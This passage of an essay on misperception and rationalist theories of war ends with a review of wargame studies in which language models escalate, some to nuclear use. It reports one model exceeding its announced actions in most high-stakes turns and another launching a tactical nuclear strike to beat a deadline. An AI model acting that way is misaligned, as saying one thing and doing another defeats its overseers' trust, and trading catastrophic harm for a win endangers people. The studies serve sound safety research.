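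Lebow found the same tendency among British ministers, who had signs that Argentina might invade. Acting on those signs would have meant paying for a stronger defence of the islands or making concessions over sovereignty, both of which would have been unpopular. The ministers continued to believe they had time.

In Fearon's account, a state unsure of its opponent's resolve should revise its estimate when it gets good information. Reagan led a government close to Britain's, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Britain's determination to the Argentine junta, with which he was on good terms. If Galtieri disregarded Reagan's warning because he was already too committed to believe it, a clearer British threat at that point might also have failed, though it might have worked before the junta committed itself.

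Motivated reasoning can also favour peace. Throughout the 1930s, British leaders believed that Germany would devastate London from the air at the start of a war. They overestimated the damage per ton of bombs by a factor of 25. The German air force existed mainly to support ground troops and had neither the plans nor the aircraft for a bombing campaign against cities. Jervis is struck by how little effort went into the estimate, given how much British policy depended on it. Almost every analyst extrapolated from the few German raids on London during the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study.

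Jervis thinks the belief that bombing could decide wars was convenient for both the Royal Air Force and supporters of appeasement. The Royal Air Force owed its independence from the army and navy to this belief. Supporters of appeasement could use it to argue that war would be terribly costly, and that Britain should spend its limited money on aircraft instead of an army that might tie it to France. The resulting fear made Britain more reluctant to confront Germany. Jervis calls this "self-deterrence" because German threats alone do not explain it.

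The case also shows a weakness in this kind of explanation. Churchill and other opponents of appeasement overestimated the German air force as well, and Jervis finds a motive for them too, since a large German force was an argument for a larger British one. If people on both sides of the debate had a motive for the same belief, then motives can't explain why some people held it and others didn't. Memories of the earlier raids alone might explain the overestimates. Jervis accepts that these memories mattered but doubts that they were the main cause. A stronger test would compare officials who had the same information but had motives to reach different conclusions.

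People also tend to overlook the drawbacks of policies they favour. A leader preoccupied with what a compromise would give up is likely to decide that standing firm is safe, while one preoccupied with the danger of war may decide that retreating would lose little. Jervis treats this as a limit on reasoning, not a motivated error, but the results can be much the same. Before 1914, for example, Germany made enemies of Russia and Britain when it already had one in France. When its leaders let their treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, they expected ideological differences to keep Russia and France apart. They later built a large navy against Britain, believing that Britain's quarrels with France and Russia would force it to come to terms with Germany. By 1907 Britain, France and Russia had settled their main disputes with each other.

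### Gambling to avoid a loss

Leaders may also take risks to avoid accepting a loss. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of this. It holds that people care about gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they already have, rather than about where they end up, as standard economic models assume. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. For example, most people refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. In a classroom experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug. Those students wanted $7.12 on average to part with it, while students without one, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.50.

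People usually avoid risk when they stand to gain, but many seek it when they face a loss. Kahneman and Renshon describe a choice between losing $900 for certain and taking a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is the same, but a large majority take the gamble. One reason is that each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Another, which they think is probably more important, is that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain.

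Suppose a government that is losing a war can settle now and give up 50, or fight on with an 80 per cent chance of losing 70 and a 20 per cent chance of losing nothing. Fighting on loses 56 on average, so the government should settle. But suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root, so that a loss four times as large hurts twice as much. Settling then brings pain of √50, about 7.1, while fighting on brings expected pain of 0.8 × √70, about 6.7. The government therefore fights on, even though it loses more on average. The extra weight that people give to certain losses would make settling look even worse.

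Weighing losses more heavily than gains can also spoil negotiations. Suppose two rivals each offer to cut ten missiles, and each sees its own cut as a loss and the other's as a gain. If losses count double, each feels it is giving up 20 missiles to get 10. Captured territory creates a similar problem. The winner soon regards it as its own, while the loser still sees it as something to recover, so any settlement looks like a loss to one of them.

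Jervis gives Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 as examples of this pattern. Neither government thought it could keep what it had by staying at peace. Japan's leaders expected the American oil embargo to destroy the position they had built up, and China's leaders feared an American army on their border. The United States saw deterrence as a way to stop others from seizing gains, so it underestimated the pressure on both governments to act and how strong a threat it would have needed to stop them.

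Both cases can be explained without prospect theory, however. A fully rational government will also fight if it expects its position to collapse under peace, as B did in the earlier example when A was about to become stronger. To show that loss aversion was at work, a historian would have to show that the government took a worse gamble than it would have taken for an equal gain. That is difficult when nobody knows what odds the leaders had in mind. The reference point is also a problem, because after a government fights, it is easy to say that it must have been comparing its position with something better. Kahneman and Renshon themselves consider it unreasonable to expect a theory of choices between monetary gambles to predict decisions about war.

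Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more recent case with the same ambiguity. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer suggested that the invasion's disappointing results might make Putin willing to take more military risks. That September, Putin called up 300,000 reservists and claimed to annex four regions that the Russian army only partly held. Prospect theory would predict this. But Putin may also have feared for his own position if Russia lost, which would be reason enough to keep fighting even without any bias.

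Prospect theory also gives reasons to expect restraint. Suppose a state content with what it has could start a war with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 15. On average it would gain 2.5. If losses count double, the war is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, and the state stays at peace. Loss aversion is therefore dangerous mainly when a state believes it is already losing. The danger depends heavily on what leaders regard as normal, and two rivals may each regard as normal the time when they were strongest.

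### Do most biases favour hawks?

In 2007, Kahneman and Renshon first reported in *Foreign Policy* magazine that they had listed the biases psychologists had discovered over the previous few decades and noticed that almost all of them favoured hawks, by which they mean people inclined to suspicion and aggression in a conflict and wary of concessions. If a leader hears advice from a hawk and a dove, these biases will make the hawk's argument more persuasive than it deserves to be.

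Kahneman and Renshon's 2009 chapter covers seven biases. Three are overestimating oneself, aversion to losses and willingness to gamble when facing a loss. Two more contribute to spirals. People explain a rival's conduct by its character, and they assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. The first of these two is hard to correct. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They relied heavily on the essay's position even when they knew that the writer had not chosen it. Kahneman and Renshon point out that when an enemy behaves well, people instead attribute its behaviour to circumstances. A hawk can therefore treat hostility as proof of the enemy's bad character, and concessions as proof only that pressure works.

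A sixth bias leads people to neglect the chance that a contingency will never arise. After the 1967 war, Israeli hawks opposed returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt because it would be valuable if the two countries fought again. Suppose that keeping Sinai meant a 40 per cent chance of another war and a 10 per cent chance of losing that war if it came, while returning Sinai changed these chances to 10 per cent and 20 per cent. Returning it would double the chance of losing a war if one came, but halve the overall chance of defeat from 4 per cent to 2. Someone who thinks only about what would happen in a war will miss this. Israel agreed to return Sinai in 1978, and the peace has lasted. Kahneman and Renshon take this as strong evidence against the hawks, though one successful treaty can't show what the odds were at the time.

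The last bias is reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an enemy made it. Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan written by the Israeli government. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those who knew it was Israeli. The bias also appeared among Israelis of different political views, as Jewish hawks thought a proposal bad for the country if they believed it came from Yitzhak Rabin's more dovish government.

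Some of this suspicion is reasonable. An enemy who proposes a deal presumably expects to benefit from it, and may know of a weakness that the other side has missed. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders have a duty to be wary, and claim only that leaders are warier than a neutral observer would be. The Israeli experiment shows that people judge a plan partly by its source, but not how much of this is a mistake. Mistaken or not, valuing an offer less because it came from an enemy can prevent a settlement. If B offers A 60 of the 100 points, and A values the offer at only 45 because it came from B, A will prefer a war from which it expects 50.

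The evidence that biases generally favour hawks is much weaker than the evidence for the individual biases. Kahneman and Renshon call the pattern a "chance observation", found no deep reason for it and do not claim that it always holds. Most of the experiments on their list did not involve international conflict. Counting biases also does not measure their strength, and one strong bias towards caution could outweigh several weak ones in the other direction.

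Several biases can favour peace. Loss aversion restrains a contented state, and exaggerated fear of war restrained Britain. Leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations as well as about battles. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, adds that a state unaware that it is in danger may refrain from a war it would otherwise have started. But he thinks misperceptions more often raise the risk of war, and he warns that pessimism can be dangerous too. In the earlier example of a ten-year dispute, B attacked because A's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.6 to 0.9. B would also have attacked if it had only imagined the rise.

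A bias that favours hawks does not always make war more likely, either. When Hitler rearmed Germany, many politicians excused this as a reaction to the harsh peace terms of 1919. Kahneman and Renshon remark that one might wish more of them had made the usual error and blamed his character. Being too suspicious of an aggressor who could still be deterred may do less harm than judging a frightened rival accurately but too late.

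### Do groups correct their members' errors?

Leaders rarely decide on war alone, and critics of psychological theories have long doubted that individuals' biases survive in cabinets and committees. That should depend on whether the members err in the same direction. If A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and ten advisers' estimates are scattered evenly around that figure, their average will be about right. But if the advisers are all optimists and their estimates are scattered around 0.75, the average will be about 0.75, and adding more such optimists won't help. Discussion can correct a shared bias only if somebody recognises it and persuades the others.

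*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, tested whether groups are less biased than individuals. Its three large experiments covered reactive devaluation, the willingness to gamble when facing losses, and the intentionality bias, a tendency to assume that harmful acts are deliberate. Groups showed these biases just as much as individuals did. Groups with a hierarchy did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Wayne told the Harvard Gazette that the results challenge the idea that groups are a "panacea" for bad decisions.

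These are the best available tests, and they weaken the argument that psychology matters only for lone dictators. But the groups tested were very different from a real cabinet, whose members know each other, have staffs and intelligence services, and may argue for weeks. A cabinet might do better than strangers in an experiment, or it might do worse because, as Friedman notes, people who already share a view can push each other towards a more extreme version of it.

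A leader's own experience may matter more than the number of advisers. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, compares George H. W. Bush's decisions in the Gulf War of 1991 with those of his son George W. Bush in the Iraq War of 2003. Several of the same people advised both presidents. Saunders argues that the father's long experience of foreign policy made him better able to supervise his advisers and get useful information from them, and that the advisers' experience could not make up for the son's lack of it. Friedman observes that senior officials in the younger Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country. The comparison is suggestive, but the two wars had very different aims. The elder Bush never tried to occupy Iraq, so his advisers did not have to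 judge how hard it would be to stabilise, which the younger Bush's advisers got wrong.

Telling officials about a bias can reduce it, at least briefly. Friedman had a random group of them spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. He scored each answer by the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. Those who read the warning averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, almost entirely because they had become more cautious. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. Answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.250, better than the average in either group.

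## Can rationalist models absorb misperception?

Blainey's explanation of war as a disagreement about relative strength leaves out what two governments on the brink of war can learn from each other's willingness to fight. A government that expected to do badly would usually look for a settlement, so an opponent's willingness to fight suggests that it has good reasons for confidence, and each side should become less sure of itself. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued that fully rational governments would keep revising their estimates this way until at least one preferred to settle. If they are right, the wars Blainey described require leaders who reason badly.

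### Why willingness to fight is news

Fey and Ramsay begin with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins a point, the lower loses one, and each player pays a small fee. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. She would win more often than she lost against a random roll. But Bob would refuse to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, the best she can do is tie. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so should Bob. Anyone who still agrees must then have a 5 or a 6, which makes a 5 too weak as well. That leaves only the 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing. So nobody plays, whatever they roll.

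The same reasoning applies to governments with secret reports on their own troops, provided they have a common prior, meaning that both give the same probability to every possible situation before either receives any private information. Suppose both sides chose war out of optimism in some situations. In each of these, A and B would both expect more from war than from a settlement. Averaged over all of them, using the shared starting probabilities, both would still expect more from war than from a settlement. But that is impossible, because the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, as do their shares of a settlement, and both lose something by fighting.

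Fey and Ramsay also assume that war requires both sides' consent and that either side can choose a settlement instead until fighting starts. They compare this to having a hot line, which at least one government will want to use if both know they are about to fight.

Fey and Ramsay prove that leaders with many failings of reasoning still won't fight out of mutual optimism alone. For example, a leader may learn from news that arrives but draw no conclusion when none does, or may ignore unpleasant reports. Two kinds of error do break this result. One is ruling out the situation one is actually in. An example shows the other. Suppose A would win in one situation, which has a probability of 3/7, and lose in two others, which have a probability of 2/7 each. B can't tell the three apart, so it correctly puts its own chance of winning at 4/7. A would know if it were in the winning situation. In either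 losing situation, A rules out the other losing one but fails to notice that it would have known if it were winning. It then compares 3/7 with 2/7 and puts its chance of winning at 3/5. The two estimates add up to about 1.17, so A and B will fight if they expect war to do little enough damage.

A has used the evidence that rules out a bad possibility and overlooked the evidence that rules out the good one. This is much like the motivated reasoning Lebow found in leaders who needed their challenge to succeed.

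Fey and Ramsay then prove that any model in which leaders share a prior but process information badly is equivalent to one in which they process it perfectly but start from different priors. In both models, leaders face the same choices with the same expected results. The reverse also holds. Fey and Ramsay regard the choice between the two as largely a matter of taste. Formal models can therefore accommodate misperception, but theorists still need psychology to explain why leaders make one error and not another.

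The article concludes that historians should prefer other explanations of war, such as German fears in 1914 that Russia would soon be too strong. That advice is sound only if the leaders were close to rational, an assumption that contradicts psychological theories.

### Can one side always choose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), replied that the hot line makes peace too easy. Suppose B would rather fight than live with the present border, while A is content with it. If A can always reopen talks when B turns to force, B can never attack, so A has no reason to concede anything. In their model of this situation, war never happens and the border never moves, whatever either side believes about its strength.

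In the model Slantchev and Tarar prefer, A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights. Suppose the prize is 100, war costs each side 10, and B's chance of winning is either 0.75 or 0.25, but only B knows which. A strong B will accept nothing less than 65, while a weak B will accept 15. If A offers 65, it keeps 35 for certain. If it offers 15, it keeps 85 from a weak B but has to fight a strong one, which is worth only 15 to A. The low offer is better on average if A thinks the probability that B is strong is below 5/7. War therefore breaks out exactly when A is hopeful enough to make the low offer and B is strong. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism and conclude that Blainey's explanation can be made fully rational.

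Fey and Ramsay had objected that, in models of this kind, A would want to improve its offer as soon as B refused, since the refusal shows that B is strong. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if B has many possible levels of strength, one refusal could leave A hopeful enough to make another low offer. They also doubt that a government can always stop a war at the last moment. The hot line is a fair description of a slow confrontation in which each side watches the other mobilise, but a poor one of a surprise attack.

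But Slantchev and Tarar use "optimism" very broadly. A still makes the low offer when it thinks B is 70 per cent likely to be strong and puts its own chance of winning at only 40 per cent. A expects 30 from war, so it would rather give up 65 than fight, and a strong B would accept 65. Both sides therefore prefer that deal to war, but A risks war in the hope of a better one, which is Fearon's gamble under private information. In Blainey's account, the two sides' estimates leave no deal that both prefer to war.

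### Disagreeing about the same facts

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped the assumption of a common prior in their 2004 model, which they defend in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006). In the model, two nations start with different beliefs about who would win a fight to a decisive end, and neither changes its mind just because the other disagrees. Fighting can then resolve the disagreement, because battles provide evidence that talks did not provide.

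Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, complained that explaining war by differences in governments' prior beliefs comes close to saying that nations fight because they like to. If schooling, culture and experience explain why two governments disagree, a model can treat them as kinds of information; otherwise, the disagreement remains unexplained.

Rational governments with a common prior can also come to disagree after learning the same fact. Suppose governments A and B start with six equally likely situations, and A would win a war in two of them. A's intelligence narrows the six to three, and B's narrows them to a different three. Each set contains one situation in which A wins, so both governments put A's chance of winning at 1/3. Both then learn that they can rule out a particular situation in which A would have lost. If it was among B's three but not A's, B now puts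 A's chance at 1/2, while A still puts it at 1/3.

Disagreement of this kind can't last if the two keep telling each other their estimates and revising them, but real disagreements often do. Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics. Précis to a Symposium*, calls the school that followed Fearon's article "hyper-rationalist". He objects that if people reasoned as these models assume, experts with the same data would disagree much less than they do. Fearon had classed such disagreements as bounded rationality and left them outside his theory. Kirshner's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that real governments share a prior, but a weaker reason to stop using the common prior as a standard of comparison, since without one it is hard to say how much of a disagreement is due to secrets.

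### Mistrust between states that reason correctly

In the spiral described earlier, A became too suspicious because it thought a peaceful B would have no reason to arm. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that arming can increase fear even if nobody makes this mistake. Suppose 30 per cent of states like B are greedy and always arm. The rest want only security, but half of them are frightened enough to arm, and A knows all this. Out of 100 such states, 30 greedy ones and 35 frightened ones will arm. When B arms, A should raise its estimate of the chance that B is greedy from 30 per cent to 46 per cent. If B is only frightened, A has become more suspicious of a peaceful state by reasoning correctly.

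A state that holds back from arming can reassure its rival for the same reason. But the restraint has to involve some risk, because a greedy state would also give up a weapon of no military value. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that would suffer greatly from an arms race or a war, are especially likely to hold back to show that they are peaceful.

Kydd also concluded that tragic spirals between two peaceful states should make up only a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, show that this need not be true of rivals who interact repeatedly. They study one narrow kind of misperception, in which a state mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one.

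Suppose A and B are both peaceful, but each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is a hostile state that always acts aggressively. Each misreads the other's moves 2 per cent of the time. A makes a peaceful move, and B misreads it. Because a peaceful state would rarely look hostile, B's estimate jumps from 10 to 85 per cent, and it acts aggressively in its next move. A doesn't know that B misread it. Even after allowing for a possible misreading by either side, A raises its estimate to 74 per cent. If that is enough to make both act aggressively from then on, neither will see anything to change its mind.

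If misreadings happened 20 per cent of the time, B's estimate would have risen only to 36 per cent. Better information therefore makes misreadings rarer but each one more convincing and more damaging. In another version of the model, each generation remembers only the other side's latest move. Peace returns from time to time, because people realise that a long-running conflict is little evidence of who started it, but a new misreading restarts the conflict. The share of time spent in conflict doesn't shrink to zero even when misreadings become extremely rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to the civil wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which repeatedly stopped and restarted after 1851.

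The outcome is very different if A can see that B has misread it. A then understands why B has turned hostile and keeps making peaceful moves until B reads one correctly. The lasting damage comes from not knowing what the other side saw. (The model also assumes that both sides care only about the present round, so neither will accept a loss now to test whether the other is peaceful. More patient governments might escape.)

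None of these misreadings comes from a cognitive bias in the psychologists' sense. By assumption, states in the model never misread a hostile act as peaceful, but they know this and allow for it. So a spiral between two peaceful states isn't enough to show that their leaders were biased.

### Can anyone predict which crises end in war?

If wars come from private information, they should be hard to predict. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that a rational government already allows in its offers for whatever it can observe about an opponent, so only what it can't observe is left to cause a war. He compares such a government to an archer, who can correct for conditions that affect every shot but not for those peculiar to one. Researchers may be able to identify pairs of states that are unlikely to fight, but Gartzke thinks they can do little better than chance at predicting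 which serious crises will end in war.

The even odds of war don't follow from Gartzke's example. Two states dispute something worth 100 and are equally likely to win a war over it. War costs A 20, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 up to some limit, say 50. Gartzke has A demand 75, which B rejects half the time, so A gets 52.5 on average. A would do better to demand 65, which B would reject only three times in ten, so A would get 54.5 on average. Gartzke's main point still holds, because neither A nor a researcher can tell in advance whether B will reject the demand.

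In a footnote, Gartzke quotes Fearon's earlier remark that scholars could predict outcomes better than leaders only if leaders had significant cognitive biases. This suggests testing whether outsiders with only the information leaders had at the time could reliably pick out the crises that ended in war. If they could, the leaders must have been misusing that information.

### Misperception or bad luck?

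Gartzke's argument also makes the historical evidence for misperception harder to interpret. In the model where A makes one offer, suppose that A faces 100 opponents and correctly thinks that 30 per cent are strong. It makes the low offer every time, and 30 wars follow. A historian who studied only those wars would find that A had thought its opponent was probably weak each time, and had been wrong. The historian would have to study all 100 cases to see that A's estimate was correct.

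Levy and Jervis both pointed out that scholars had rarely looked for misperception in crises that ended peacefully, so nobody could say whether misperception was more common before wars.

Hindsight makes this worse. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war ended judged that outcome to have been more likely than did those who weren't told. A historian who knows that Britain fought for the Falklands may likewise think the signs that it would fight were clearer than they were to leaders in Buenos Aires at the time.

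Sometimes a state has no settled intention for others to perceive. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described an American defence line in the Pacific that left out South Korea. When North Korea invaded in June, President Truman sent forces within days. Anyone who predicted before the invasion that the United States would stay out was wrong, but may have correctly understood what its leaders planned at the time.

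The best evidence of bias is therefore how leaders handled information, not whether they turned out to be right. Galtieri disregarded Reagan's warning, and Britain didn't check its estimate of German bombing. Both are hard to explain as bad luck, although even a careful government can't check everything.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems in the laboratory, where they set the true odds. Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) supports Fearon's claim that commitment problems can cause costly conflict. Such experiments show that the mechanism works on real people with the usual biases, but they don't show how many wars it explains.

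A war can also have more than one kind of cause. Blattman lists misperception as one of five, alongside unaccountable leaders, motives such as glory or vengeance, uncertainty and commitment problems. Each can narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, so a small misperception may matter a lot when another cause has already narrowed that range. In the first example, any split that gave A between 50 and 70 was better than war for both sides, so A would have had to overrate its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points to prevent a deal. If A's ruler bore none of the costs of war, an error of more than 10 points would have been enough.

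### The 2003 Iraq war

According to a 2025 essay by David Lake and a co-author for the University of California research institute IGCC, the bargaining approach holds that power affects who gets the better deal but not how likely war is. If one side is sure to win, the other should give way at the start. Iraq had no hope of defeating the United States in 2003, so the approach has to explain why Saddam Hussein didn't do more to satisfy American demands.

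Rationalist models suggest two possible explanations for the 2003 Iraq War. Saddam wanted Iran to think that Iraq might still have chemical weapons, which made it harder to convince the Americans that Iraq had none. And even a disarmed Iraq might have rearmed once the pressure eased, and it could not credibly promise not to.

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), Lake accepts that bargaining theory explains part of the Iraq War but argues that it misses a good deal. Models of war usually have two players, but Saddam was also thinking about Iran and about enemies at home. The models also include the costs of fighting but tend to leave out those of governing a defeated country, which made up most of what the United States paid. Just before the war, the White House budget director estimated its cost at 50 to 60 billion dollars, but by 2011 Congress had provided about 800 billion.

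Lake's most important criticism is that both governments handled information badly. Saddam doubted that the Americans would accept the casualties of a march on Baghdad. The Bush administration made little serious effort to work out what an occupation would involve, though Iraqi secrecy did not prevent it from doing so. These failures are difficult to fit into a model in which governments are wrong only about what their opponents hide.

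The dispute over weapons is more ambiguous. In December 2002, Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which it denied having any banned weapons. The Americans had good reason to doubt this, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes in the early 1990s. UN inspectors then searched the country and found no stockpiles, but this did little to change minds in Washington. Some scepticism was reasonable, because a search can miss things. But if a government treats every failure to find weapons as proof that they are well hidden, no inspection can reassure it.

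Even a perfect inspection might not have prevented the war. It could have shown that Iraq had no weapons in 2003, but not that it would have none in 2010.

### Would sharing information end the dispute?

Suppose both governments could see the same verified facts about each other's forces, costs and plans. If private information was all that divided them, their estimates should converge and they should settle. In a commitment problem, like the ten-year dispute described earlier, seeing these facts would not lead them to settle.

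Whether communication can correct a misperception depends on the kind of error. An honest misreading should disappear once the other side explains what it meant and can prove it. A motivated belief may survive, as Galtieri's apparently did, and so may a disagreement between two staffs that analyse the same facts differently.

If a dispute continues after both sides have seen the facts, the next test is whether they now agree about who would win a war and how much each side would lose by fighting. If they agree and still can't settle, they probably need guarantees, such as outside enforcement or a slower shift in power. If they still disagree, more facts may not help much, and they may do better to get estimates from people who have no stake in the answer. This test is hard to apply to governments because they seldom reveal so much, though it may be easier to apply to AI systems whose records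 others can inspect. It also requires full disclosure, because a single shared fact can make even rational governments disagree more, as Fey and Ramsay's example of the six situations shows.

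## Do language models escalate in simulated crises?

A simulated crisis between language models leaves a full written record, whereas historians can only guess at much of what governments were thinking in a real one. Researchers can also rerun the simulation with a different model or scenario, or add a deadline. Since 2024, they have used these records mainly to measure escalation, meaning moves to more threatening or violent actions. The results range from almost no nuclear use to nuclear use in nearly every game, partly because the studies gave the models different tasks and counted different things.

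### The first simulations

In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, copies of a single model played all eight nations. On each of 14 days, every agent wrote a short private assessment, chose up to three of the 27 actions and could send any messages it liked. Another model, GPT-3.5, then described the consequences, and the next day began. The researchers did not tell the agents that this was a simulation. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. One scenario opened with an invasion, one opened with a cyberattack and one had no triggering event. Even this last, "neutral" scenario had some conflict built in, because some nations wanted to change the existing order.

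Rivera and colleagues scored each action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. Most of the increases between the first day and the last were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario. (The article gives this as a 256 per cent increase, but the final score is 256 per cent of the first, which is a 156 per cent increase.) The nations also built up their armed forces in every scenario, although they could have disarmed.

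Nuclear attacks were rare in four of the five models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 launched an average of 1.2 per simulation and Llama-2-Chat 0.4. GPT-4-Base launched about 20 per simulation, or 7 per cent of its actions, and once gave as its reason, "We have it! Let's use it." Unlike the other four, it had not gone through post-training, the later training that shapes a model into an assistant, often using human ratings.

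The average scores don't reflect this difference. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4-Base averaged 19.1, slightly less than GPT-3.5's 20.9, despite launching 17 times as many nuclear attacks. GPT-4 took no violent action but scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which used nuclear weapons, because GPT-4 took about three times as many actions of all kinds and the score adds up even minor ones. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are therefore a better guide to what the models did.

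GPT-3.5's daily summaries may also have affected the results. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a model that decides what happens in a wargame can itself produce escalation. If GPT-3.5 described a routine exercise as a growing threat, the agents would have reacted to that description. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries no matter which model was playing, so they can't easily explain the differences between models, but they could have raised escalation overall.

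### Are models more aggressive than human experts?

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so they couldn't test whether people would have shown more restraint in the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave one wargame to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The players advised the US president in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where an American aircraft carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first of two moves, they set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and in the second move the players planned a response. They had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Each model wrote a discussion among an imaginary team of six and then chose for the team.

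Later papers have overstated the result. Payne writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive than human participants". Lamparth and colleagues write only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", and also report considerable overall agreement between models and experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

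The models were more restrained than the experts in some ways. In the first move, all three were more likely to order American forces to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon choose targets. Writing out a longer discussion first led the models to make more aggressive choices. Without any discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts, and longer discussions brought them closer. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer.

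The experts were often aggressive too. Teams that began aggressively stayed aggressive in the second move 94 per cent of the time, and those that began by calming the situation turned aggressive 65 per cent of the time. The models turned aggressive after a calming first move between 73 and 86 per cent of the time.

The models also simulated particular people poorly, playing no differently when the researchers described every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's orders, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order.

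### Nuclear use in Payne's games

Payne's games, published in February 2026, were longer and included nuclear weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. As in the early Cold War, one side had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

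Besides making its forecast, each model announced an intended action on every turn and then chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude reliably did what it had announced when little was at stake, but when its action fell in the range from a nuclear test to a first tactical strike, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

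The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw a description of each action but not the value, between −95 and 1,000, that Payne had assigned to it. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory, and it gained more when the difference was larger. A lead of five points won the game. Threats to destroy cities gained little territory unless either side had already used a nuclear weapon.

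The table shows how often each model reached each level of nuclear escalation. The percentages are out of 14 games per model, counting a model's game against itself twice, so a difference of 7 points is one game.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
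| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The most widely quoted figure from these games is 95 per cent, which Payne gives for two different outcomes. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of the games (20 of the 21), which can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, also in 95 per cent of the games. League and Dawson (2026) quote the second figure in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, although in their own wargame the models kept finding ways out of the crisis until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

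The second figure may overstate actual nuclear use. Payne counts every action from a limited tactical strike upwards, which includes two threats: aiming at major cities while demanding surrender, and giving a final warning before a strategic strike. Claude once wrote that it chose the first of these to stay "below actual nuclear use". Payne notes that models made such threats three times when no one had used a nuclear weapon. Even if three games went no further than threats, nuclear weapons would still have been used in 17 of the 21.

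### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Having a deadline made little difference to how violently Claude and Gemini played on average, but it made a large difference to GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six of them. When it played itself without a deadline, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

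GPT-5.2's reasoning shows the effect of the deadline. In a contest for mineral rights, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

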